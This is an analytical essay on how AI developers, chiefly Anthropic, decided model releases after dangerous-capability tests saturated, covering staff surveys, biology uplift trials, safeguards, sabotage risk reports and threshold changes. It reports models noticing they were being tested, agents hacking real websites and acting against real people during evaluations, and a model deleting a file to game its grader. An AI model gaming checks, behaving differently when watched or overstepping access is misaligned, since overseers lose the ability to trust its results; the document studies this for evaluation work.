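When a model scores too high for a test to rule out a capability, its developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and with which safeguards. The developer can ask people who know the model well, run trials with human participants, apply the stronger safeguards without determining whether the model has the capability, or change its own rules. Anthropic did all four between May 2025 and August 2026.

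Anthropic's procedure has always involved judgement. For Claude Opus 4.6, the teams that tested the model reported their findings, a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. These two have little to decide when a model fails tests that any dangerous model should pass, but for Opus 4.6 they had to weigh evidence that is much harder to score.

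### The staff survey

For AI research, that evidence was mainly a survey. Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

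Several of the five positive answers seemed inconsistent with other things the respondents had said. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

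That figure was slightly wrong. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. More accurately, according to METR, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say.

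Anthropic used a survey because it thinks that measuring a model's effect on real research could be "more efficient and ultimately more accurate" than building another fixed set of tasks. Its earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time it included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. It acknowledged the drawback that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

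The written comments were probably more useful than the count. Some respondents had seen Opus 4.6 finish a week of entry-level work in less than a day with some guidance. But they also found that it missed simple solutions, struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. They estimated that it raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. These comments help explain how a model could do so well on short research tasks and still be unable to replace a researcher.

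The count is weak evidence, largely because of the 50% cutoff. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16. Mowshowitz argues that even a 10% chance should be enough to treat the threshold as reached, because the policy requires Anthropic to rule the capability out, not just consider it unlikely. METR suggests adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people answer with any percentage.

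The follow-up could also correct mistakes in only one direction, because Anthropic contacted only the five people who had given worrying answers. If some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" had been thinking of a harder threshold than the real one, nobody would have found out. METR adds that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, and these gave it no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

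METR found smaller problems with the survey's wording. The opening line described the survey to staff as a main input to the threshold decision, and the key question sat under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubts that people can judge such things well. In its own 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Judging what a model might do with better tools is even harder, and respondents may not have known about the experimental scaffold that more than doubled Opus 4.6's score on the kernel task.

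Anthropic also didn't say in advance how many positive survey answers would count as reaching the threshold. It expected a model at the threshold to get many, from most or all parts of the company. Mowshowitz asks whether it would have taken more than one. If Anthropic had set the number at four, the first round would have met it.

The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that Opus 4.6 was not an obvious substitute for a junior researcher, but it does little to show that the chance of it being one was small. Later answers seem to have been less reassuring. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a substantial number of engineers were saying by August that Claude might fully replace junior employees within several months.

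### Trials with experts

For biology, Anthropic relied mainly on studies in which people used the model or tried to get dangerous help from it. One trial of creative biology tested whether Opus 4.6 could raise good biologists to the level of the best in the world. Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology took part, some with Claude and the rest with only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write a detailed report on a new biological workflow, and several experts graded each report.

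The group with Claude scored about twice as high. Anthropic had said in advance that it would look for a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded. The second condition was not met, because the graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to work. Anthropic concluded that the model speeds up research and brainstorming but doesn't supply the creative insight that a novel weapon would need.

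Mowshowitz replies that some people would call doubled performance "substantial uplift", and the CBRN-4 threshold concerned substantial uplift to state programmes. The reply is partly persuasive, but a doubled score on a grading scale doesn't mean that a programme would be twice as likely to succeed. If neither group can produce a workable plan, both may still be far from a weapon. The trial's small size is a bigger problem. If ten people had the model's help and none fully succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. A state programme would also give its scientists much longer than the trial's three days.

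Small trials are also hard to compare with one another. In the trial of virus-recovery protocols, biologists using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, so the difference may be due to the shorter deadline rather than to the newer model being slightly less helpful.

Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and immunologists, probe the model on every stage from choosing an agent to spreading it. They found it useful for summarising literature and producing ideas quickly, but also found that it flattered its users, invented citations, and couldn't reliably tell good ideas from implausible ones. Unlike a fixed exam, experts can follow up a surprising answer and find weaknesses that nobody had thought to test.

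A conclusion from this kind of probing still depends on the model failing at something, so it has the same weaknesses as a low score. The experts may not have got the model to perform at its best, and an attacker may not need the skill it lacks. Mowshowitz argues, for example, that a model's poor strategic judgement matters less if the attacker is stuck on a technical step or lacks one particular piece of knowledge.

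Developers have nevertheless come to depend on such evidence. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's biology decision for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, and found that it was based mostly on the model's failures in sessions with human testers. The newest automated test for the threshold that MCNAIR knew of was from May.

### The trial with 153 novices

By 2025, written tests could no longer settle whether a model helps an amateur do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The tasks were modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

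Help from the models made no significant difference. Among the people who had it, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

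In the trial, novices with AI help did not do much better than novices without it, even though models of that period already scored well on written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, had matched or beaten human experts on three written biology tests by the spring of 2025. The trial is some of the best evidence that a model can cross a rule-out threshold set at expert level and still be of little practical use to an amateur.

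But the result is less reassuring than a low test score. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. With about 76 people in each group, the difference would not have been statistically significant even if the AI group had finished at twice the rate of the other group. The trial also didn't measure the effect on people who already have laboratory training, who may be the more likely attackers.

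The trial's result also applies only to the models that the novices used. Hong and colleagues ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. A developer could reasonably use the trial to argue that the written tests overstated the risk from the models of 2025. To argue the same about a model released a year later, the developer would need reason to think that the newer model is no better at guiding a beginner.

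### Strong safeguards without an answer

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by acting as if the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections. These included tighter security for the model's weights, as well as classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones.

This approach makes good use of a rule-out test, because a developer can protect against a dangerous model without first showing that it is dangerous. If the alarm is false, the safeguards still block questions from legitimate biologists, among other drawbacks. Anthropic later reduced these drawbacks by releasing the same model in two forms. It describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the version for general use, with extra restrictions on biology and hacking, and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with a different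 level of safeguards.

A company can apply stronger safeguards as a precaution only if it has already decided what they are. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it hadn't worked out the detailed protections for its highest AI research threshold, and it described its work on the threat model for state weapons programmes as preliminary. Mowshowitz called the second gap "flat out unacceptable", given how close the models were getting.

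Developers also need evidence that their safeguards work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some traffic from outside contractors had bypassed its biological classifiers because the system had labelled it as internal. The gap lasted almost a year, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of chats affected at 133 million. Anthropic has no sign that anyone used the gap to make a weapon. A mistake like this matters a great deal once a developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable of the harm.

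### The sabotage report for Opus 4.6

Anthropic took a similar approach to AI research. Under its policy at the time, a model that reached the AI R&D-4 threshold needed ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had identified the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already written a practice case, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found that the risk from the models in use that summer was "very low, but not fully negligible".

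When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model. It wanted to meet the reporting requirement without relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. In February 2026 it published a report on Opus 4.6 while still maintaining that the model was below that threshold. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security, so Anthropic had in effect met both requirements that would have applied if it had declared the threshold crossed.

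In a sabotage report, a developer argues that a model is unlikely to do harm even if it could, because it has no dangerous goals and people would catch it if it misbehaved. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly in the report on Opus 4.6, though some parts needed more analysis. A developer who relies on such a report has to show how the model will behave rather than what it can do, which is not obviously easier.

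Opus 4.6 could often detect when it was being tested, which may make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found so many mentions of testing in the model's reasoning that it couldn't reach a formal assessment in the time it had. AISI had access to an early version for three working days.

The argument that people would notice misbehaviour also has problems. Anthropic later found that, in one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. In three incidents, they hacked real websites. The company discovered this only during a large review that followed similar trouble at OpenAI. Mowshowitz asks how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice something worse.

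### From thresholds to risk reports

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, made the company less dependent on yes-or-no answers about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic now publishes a broad assessment of its models every three to six months. *Risk Report* (2026), for February, was the first. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how that model changes the analysis. The reports cover what the models can do, how they behave, which safeguards are used and how much risk remains.

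Relying on a report is sensible once a model has crossed a rule-out threshold. The harm a model causes depends on its safeguards and users as well as its abilities, and a report can cover all three. Developers can also use a report to describe a gradual increase in risk, which a threshold reduces to a single jump. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, it wrote that the model had not reached the AI research threshold but that it held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model", a change that a yes-or-no result would not have shown.

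But outsiders find a report harder to check than a score. Anthropic rates risks as "very low" or "low", and Mowshowitz points out that these terms have no strict definition. In August, the company raised its rating for misaligned models from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also retrospectively raised its February rating for known biological and chemical weapons after discovering the gap in its classifiers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its rating for automated research at low but was less confident in it, partly because its best task-based tests had saturated.

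The August report quantifies some of the risk from novel biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic gives each capable actor a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. If an attempt succeeds, there is a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. With ten such actors, the range would be roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest overall estimates Mowshowitz quotes.

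The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and none of the inputs is a test score. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low and objects that the chance of success should depend on how much help the AI gives. Otherwise, a model could become far more useful to weapons programmes without changing the estimate.

### Thresholds that move

Anthropic also revised the thresholds. In August it said it regards even its new threshold for AI research, a doubling in the pace of progress, as a possible early warning. The danger it mainly has in mind is much more extreme, with AI systems improving one another so quickly that effective computing power grows at least a thousandfold in a year. The threshold now serves partly as a rule-out line, since Anthropic doesn't treat reaching it as proof that the danger has arrived.

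Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. The Next Web reports that the August revision changed CB-2 to require that a model "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, rather than only "significantly help".

The timing of the rewording gives some reason for suspicion. In June, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That comes very close to the old wording of the threshold, and the new wording makes it easier to defend the decision that the model is below CB-2.

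There is a reasonable case for the change, because "significantly help" is so vague that a good search engine might qualify, and a developer that learns its threshold is in the wrong place should move it. But the new version leaves out ways of helping that don't replace an expert, such as making an existing team much faster. Mowshowitz accepts that developers sometimes need to relax their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is about to break one. He expects Anthropic and its competitors to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it is obviously dangerous but technically below the line.

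An outside audit would help settle which kind of change this was. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but didn't.

### The decisions of late 2026

Anthropic's conclusions have changed little while its evidence has become less clear. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and judged that the model was not close to being able to replace its researchers. In November it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but doubted that the tests behind it would catch a sudden leap in ability before it happened.

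The safeguards no longer follow these decisions exactly. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of weapon for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it had concluded the model was below CB-2. The article proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, defined by how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks. That would give the company a published rule for adding protections below CB-2, which it already does case by case.

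OpenAI mostly did the opposite with GPT-6.2 Astra, accepting a Critical rating in hacking and High ratings in its other two categories. It had strong direct evidence for the hacking rating, and AISI concluded that the model's success against the Zero Energy network supported that rating. Because OpenAI accepted these ratings, it has to show that its safeguards are good enough, but it no longer has to argue that the model can't do the harm.

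### Has judgement replaced evidence?

Critics of the Opus 4.6 decision thought Anthropic had abandoned the purpose of its policy. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote *Declare and Justify*, called the reliance on a staff survey "totally against the spirit of the original RSP". He thought the original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt to development. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the process "objectively nuts", but had some sympathy for a company whose competitors faced no pressure to do better. Mowshowitz described a pattern of models "ripping past" the tests while executives decide by intuition.

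Anthropic can answer that the tests no longer provided that evidence. If 95% of harmless models would cross a line, treating every crossing as proof of danger would mean stopping for almost every model, and ignoring the opinions of people who use the model daily would leave the company with less information. The critics also didn't show that the conclusion was wrong. Mowshowitz looked at the same test results, saw that Opus 4.6 was slightly above some lines and somewhat below others, and found it plausible that the model was close to the threshold but had not reached it.

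That answer justifies using judgement, but not resolving the doubt in favour of the more convenient conclusion. In May 2025 Anthropic's policy let it keep its existing safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, and nobody claimed that Opus 4.6 was that far from AI R&D-4. The sabotage report was the right response because it didn't depend on Anthropic judging the model's ability correctly. The survey was a much weaker basis for a decision, and its result should have been less prominent.

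METR, an outside reviewer, agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. It also objected that Anthropic's overall argument dealt only with full automation, although AI could speed up progress enormously by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction. METR based its conclusion largely on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report, in the months since release, of the model automating an important field of research.

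Months of uneventful public use are good evidence, but a developer can't have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model. It can get some of it by first giving the model to a small group. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, and in April offered the model to a limited group of partners. For weapons and hacking, limiting access exposes far fewer people to a mistake. It helps much less for automated AI research, because that risk begins inside the company.

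## Can better tests restore the information?

Anthropic relied on judgement because its models already passed the easier tests, so an obvious remedy is to write harder ones. Righetti proposed this in 2024, in the post that described existing tests as one-directional. Companies usually make their tests a little harder each time a model passes. Righetti wanted them instead to work out what test result would persuade a sceptical decision-maker to accept very costly safeguards, and to build that test before any model could pass it.

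### A test that would convince a sceptic

Righetti's example is a large randomised trial in which people with no expertise try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half have an AI mentor, and the rest have only the internet. Each participant gets $50,000, perhaps three months, and a secure lab equipped like a garage lab. They have to find the instructions, buy the equipment and learn the hands-on skills on their own. To limit the danger, the organisers could choose a defective virus that causes mild symptoms at worst, and hand the riskiest steps to a trusted red team that works with law enforcement.

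If a model got many amateurs through all this, a sceptic would have few objections. The trial is therefore a rule-in evaluation, because a harmless model would very rarely succeed. The trial's difficulty also makes failure less reassuring, since a dangerous model might fail too, for instance because three months was slightly too short.

The developer in the earlier example starts with a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose that half of dangerous models pass the hard test, and only 1% of harmless ones do. Of 1,000 models, 108 pass and 100 of those are dangerous, so a pass raises the chance of danger from 20% to 93%. But 100 of the 892 models that fail are also dangerous, so a failure lowers the chance from 20% to only 11%.

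The developer learns more by running the hard test alongside the original easy one. The table assumes that every model that passes the hard test also passes the easy one.

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails both tests | 4 | 480 | 0.8% |
| Passes only the easy test | 96 | 312 | 24% |
| Passes both tests | 100 | 8 | 93% |

Together, the tests remove 0.33 bits of the developer's uncertainty, compared with 0.19 for the easy test alone. But about 40% of models are still in the middle row, where the developer knows hardly more than before testing.

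Righetti's trial would be expensive. Giving $50,000 each to 153 people, the number in Hong's laboratory trial, would cost $7.7 million, excluding laboratory costs. A trial that size could still miss a moderate effect. If 5% of people succeed without the model and 10% with it, the trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and the allowances would cost $43 million. If the model raises the success rate to 50%, 20 people in each group are enough. A trial designed to detect only a very large effect is therefore affordable, but it would miss the effect of a model that doubled the number of successful attackers.

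By 2025, developers had tested on a much smaller scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon.

The trial would also take long enough that the company would probably have a newer model by the end. A negative result would go out of date much faster than a positive one, because a stronger successor to a dangerous model is probably dangerous as well.

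Realistic tests can also cause harm. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which AISI gave AI agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By October it could resume most of its work. Cutting off the internet entirely would be safer, but Gekker and colleagues point out that the test might then no longer represent a realistic attack.

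### Getting more from each run

Testers can also learn more from the tests they already have. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model either finds the hidden text or doesn't. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes this as convenient to grade but a poor measure of progress. AISI therefore breaks tasks into checkpoints and uses automatic graders to identify from the logs where models get stuck. Its staff also give models hints on hard tasks to see how close they are to succeeding.

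Checkpoints are most valuable on long tasks, where complete success is rare. In a hypothetical 32-step attack, a model must complete the steps in order and stops at its first failure. The table shows how the results depend on the model's chance of success at each step.

| Success at each step | Completes the whole attack | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
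| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |

A model that succeeds at 80% of steps will almost certainly not complete the attack in any of ten runs, and one that succeeds at 90% has about a 70% chance of never completing it. A tester who records only complete successes will probably see no difference between them. A tester who also records checkpoints sees that the better model gets more than twice as far, well before any model completes the attack.

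Whether partial success matters depends on the threat. Gekker and colleagues recommend counting only complete successes when the worry is that a model will act alone, since an attack that stops partway has failed. When the worry is that a model will help a person, the success rate on each part is more relevant, because the person may be able to do the parts the model can't.

Checkpoints also help explain failures. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on industrial equipment. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the equipment. The failure is therefore very weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

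A success needs the same scrutiny. Gekker and colleagues note that a model might answer a multiple-choice question on dangerous knowledge correctly by understanding it, by eliminating the other options or by guessing. In another case they cite, a model had to debug a program, and its score depended on matching the output in a certain file. The model deleted the file and produced no output, which earned a nearly perfect score. They recommend that designers work out every way of passing in advance, to make sure that none is easier than the intended one.

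Hacking tests that use old vulnerabilities have a similar problem, because a model may remember published solutions. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model that scored 100% on ExploitBench scored 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Either way, the rebuilt test can again distinguish between strong models.

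Time and cost can separate models even when they all succeed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. That is a large difference for an attacker who wants to hit many networks, though it doesn't show whether the newer model could break into a better-defended one.

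### Tests at several levels of difficulty

Tasks that a model solves about half the time are the most informative, and a test is more likely to include some for a new model if its tasks range from easy to nearly impossible. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* converts the results of such a test into a single capability level. Testers run each task several times, calculate the success rate at each level of difficulty, and draw a curve through the results. They choose a cutoff success rate beforehand, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which its curve falls to that cutoff.

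Suppose a model solves 95% of tasks at level 1, 70% at level 2, 25% at level 3 and 4% at level 4. Interpolating linearly between these points puts its capability level at 3.7 if the cutoff success rate is 10%, but only 2.4 if it is 50%. A low cutoff makes sense when attackers can easily retry after failing, and a high one when they need the model to be reliable. Irregular accepts that a single number loses detail, but thinks decision-makers often need one.

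Real results can be untidier. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates on FrontierCyber, in which models attack real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The method assumes that success falls as difficulty rises, but Sol did slightly better on the Hard tasks than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The designers' idea of difficulty evidently doesn't match what is difficult for these models.

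The choice of cutoff also determines whether any progress is visible. If a model's capability level is defined as the hardest category in which it succeeds at least 10% of the time, Sol and Astra are both at Hard. But the full table shows that Astra is much better, with more than four times Sol's success rate on the Easy tasks. Developers should therefore publish the success rates along with the level.

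The Elite tasks are useful because neither model solved any of them. The Hard results give a lower bound on what Astra can do, and the Elite results are evidence for an upper bound. A rule-out evaluation can't provide that evidence once a model has scored above its threshold.

### Where to aim new tests

Evaluators can't build tests for every level of danger, so they have to choose which ones to build. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modeled this choice mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangerous ability on a single scale from 0 to 10, with a capability threshold at 5. In their model, tests exist at every level, but some levels have better tests than others. An AI model always fails tests above its true level and may pass or fail those below it.

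The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which it passes a test. This is a lower bound, because a model can't pass a test above its true level but may fail the ones just below it. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit of the scale, the chance of missing a crossing when a model is already d units past the threshold is

e^(−kd)

Testers have a 14% chance of missing a model one unit past the threshold if the rate is 2, and a 61% chance if the rate is 0.5.

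Bova and colleagues then ask what happens if good testing stops just past the threshold, with the rate falling to 0.1 above level 6. The table shows the chance of missing the crossing even when a model has reached level 10. (I.e., no test at level 5 or above has detected it.)

| Detection rate up to level 6 | Same rate above level 6 | Rate of 0.1 above level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Less than 0.01% | 9% |
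| 0.5 | 8% | 41% |

Testers who don't notice when a model first passes the threshold normally get another chance at each higher capability level. Without good tests at those levels, they may never notice that the threshold was passed.

Bova and colleagues found that when developers aim new tests just above the most capable models, their estimates of capability fall further behind. Each low estimate leads the developer to aim the next tests too low. Suppose the tests stop at level 6 and the next model is at 8. The developer can't detect anything above 6, so it underestimates the model by at least 2 and builds new tests up to level 7. If the following model is at 10, the developer underestimates it by at least 3.

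Putting every test at the threshold creates a different problem. If a developer tests only around level 8, models at levels 2, 4 and 6 all fail every test. The developer sees the same result three times, even though the models are rapidly approaching the threshold. It may then cut its testing budget just when it needs to prepare safeguards. The threshold may also be too high, in which case harm could begin before a model passes any test.

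Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests of abilities near the current frontier, which track progress, and tests of more severe abilities, which limit how long it can take to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. This usefully corrects Righetti's proposal, because a developer that ran only a gold-standard trial would see few signs of danger until a model was good enough to succeed in it.

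Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so their mathematical model supports using a mixture of tests but not any particular split. It also assumes that no AI model passes a test it shouldn't, but the one that deleted its answer file did. The estimate uses only the tests that an AI model passes, and they leave the matching upper bound to future work. Leaving out failures probably undervalues severe tests, since failing them can help to rule out the worst abilities.

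### How long a hard test lasts

AISI has been building harder hacking tests for several years, and models have been saturating them faster. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs, and AISI warned that networks without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. By mid-May, a newer version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's test environment as saturated by this point.

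Constantin reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

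GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model in July, had failed every time. The success rate on Zero Energy thus rose from 0% to 100% in one model generation, with no intermediate scores to show that models were getting closer. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to estimate a test's shelf life before building it. If a test takes five months to build, designers who aim at today's best model will probably finish too late.

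Part of the difficulty is finding people to build the tests. Ghanem explains that a realistic network needs several operating systems, internal barriers, misleading clues and security monitoring, and that the people who can build one are mostly busy defending real networks.

But a rule-in test serves its purpose when a model passes it. Zero Energy gave strong evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating. Twelve successes in twelve attempts put the model's success rate on this network above 78%, with 95% confidence. Failing to predict the crossing was a real weakness, but this result is much more useful to a developer deciding on safeguards than another perfect score on Cybench.

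The result has limits that would matter less in a rule-out test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A head start makes a model's failure more reassuring, so designers of rule-out tests can make the task too easy. Designers of rule-in tests can't, because the head start may explain part of the model's success.

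### Who decides where the rule-in line belongs?

Even after a perfect trial, people would still have to decide which result is alarming. Righetti asks whether it would be scary enough if 5% of amateurs made the virus, or whether it should take 50%. The organisers would also have to agree on who counts as an amateur and which virus to use, since some are much harder to make than others. OpenAI faced a simpler version of this problem when it had experts mark people's written answers. It treated 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern, but admitted that the number was fairly arbitrary and depended heavily on who did the marking.

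Some of this disagreement is about how much harm each kind of mistake would do, rather than about the evidence. Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 times as much harm as adding unnecessary safeguards would add them once the chance of danger passed about 1%. Someone who thinks it would do only twice as much harm would wait until the chance passed about 33%. At the 24% in the middle row of the earlier table, the first person would add safeguards and the second would not, without either of them misreading the test.

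They might also disagree about what the trial should measure. If half the amateurs in each group succeeded, with or without the model, the result would be terrifying but would show no uplift. Safeguards on the model would do little good, because people could make the virus without it.

Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to settle such questions while designing a test, before they have the results. Their example of a clear threshold is a model that, 10% of the time, writes code that can spread through a network and cause damage. People can dispute the 10%, but if they do so before the test, nobody knows yet which answer will favour the developer.

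### When may a developer move the line?

A threshold agreed in advance can still turn out to be wrong. In the virology protocol trial, for example, Anthropic moved the threshold from an average of 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, which made it much harder for a model to cross.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. A protocol works only if it has none of the 18 critical failures that graders look for. If the failures are independent and equally likely, about 1 protocol in 180 has none when the average is 4.5 failures, and about 1 in 7 when the average is 1.8. Real failures probably cluster in the worst protocols, so the true shares may be higher. The line has moved from the point where success was becoming conceivable to nearer the point where an attacker could reasonably expect it.

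The timing suggests Anthropic was correcting a mistake. When it tested Opus 4.5, it said it might revise the line. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the change made no difference to that model's result. Anthropic published the new line in early February 2026, before it gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview, which later averaged 4.3. It may already have had some idea of how strong that model would be, but there's no sign that it moved the line to avoid a particular result.

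Anthropic could have preserved the early warning by keeping 4.5 as the rule-out line and adding 1.8 as an upper line. Mythos Preview would then have fallen between the two, which is a more accurate description than "below the line".

A change is harder to defend when a model is already close to the line, as when Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons. The direction of a change proves less than its timing, because evaluators set rule-out lines cautiously and will often learn later that a line was too easy to cross. But raising a line also means that more dangerous models will score below it, and a developer who treats those scores as reassuring needs to show that the extra risk is small.

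Other fields of AI testing have simple ways to handle such changes openly. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of how well models know Australian clinical policy, raised its pass mark from 90% to 95% after its creators had seen some results. It disclosed the change and reported the verdict under both marks. The leading model scored 92.7%, with a plausible range of 87.1% to 96.0%. That range includes both marks, so the test couldn't settle whether the model deserved to pass under either.

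*IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, set its rules for identifying saturated tests before the results came in. Four of its seven sets of tests turned out to be saturated. The maintainer kept the original scoring for that version because changing the weights after seeing the results would have made the comparison invalid. An AI developer that finds a threshold in the wrong place could likewise judge the current model by the old threshold and apply the new one only from the next model onwards.

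## How should a risk model weight a test that has been crossed?

A quantitative risk model multiplies many numbers together, so its builders need a number for every step, even where the only relevant test is no longer informative. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has made one of the first detailed attempts to turn benchmark scores into estimates of harm. Its work shows how a score can be useful in a risk model and what goes wrong when AI models become too capable for the benchmark to measure.

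### From a benchmark score to a probability

SaferAI began with a small pilot in March 2025. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) imagined a crime group that sends carefully targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The pilot covered one step, in which the group develops and deploys its malware after the phishing has worked. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success at this step at 25% without AI.

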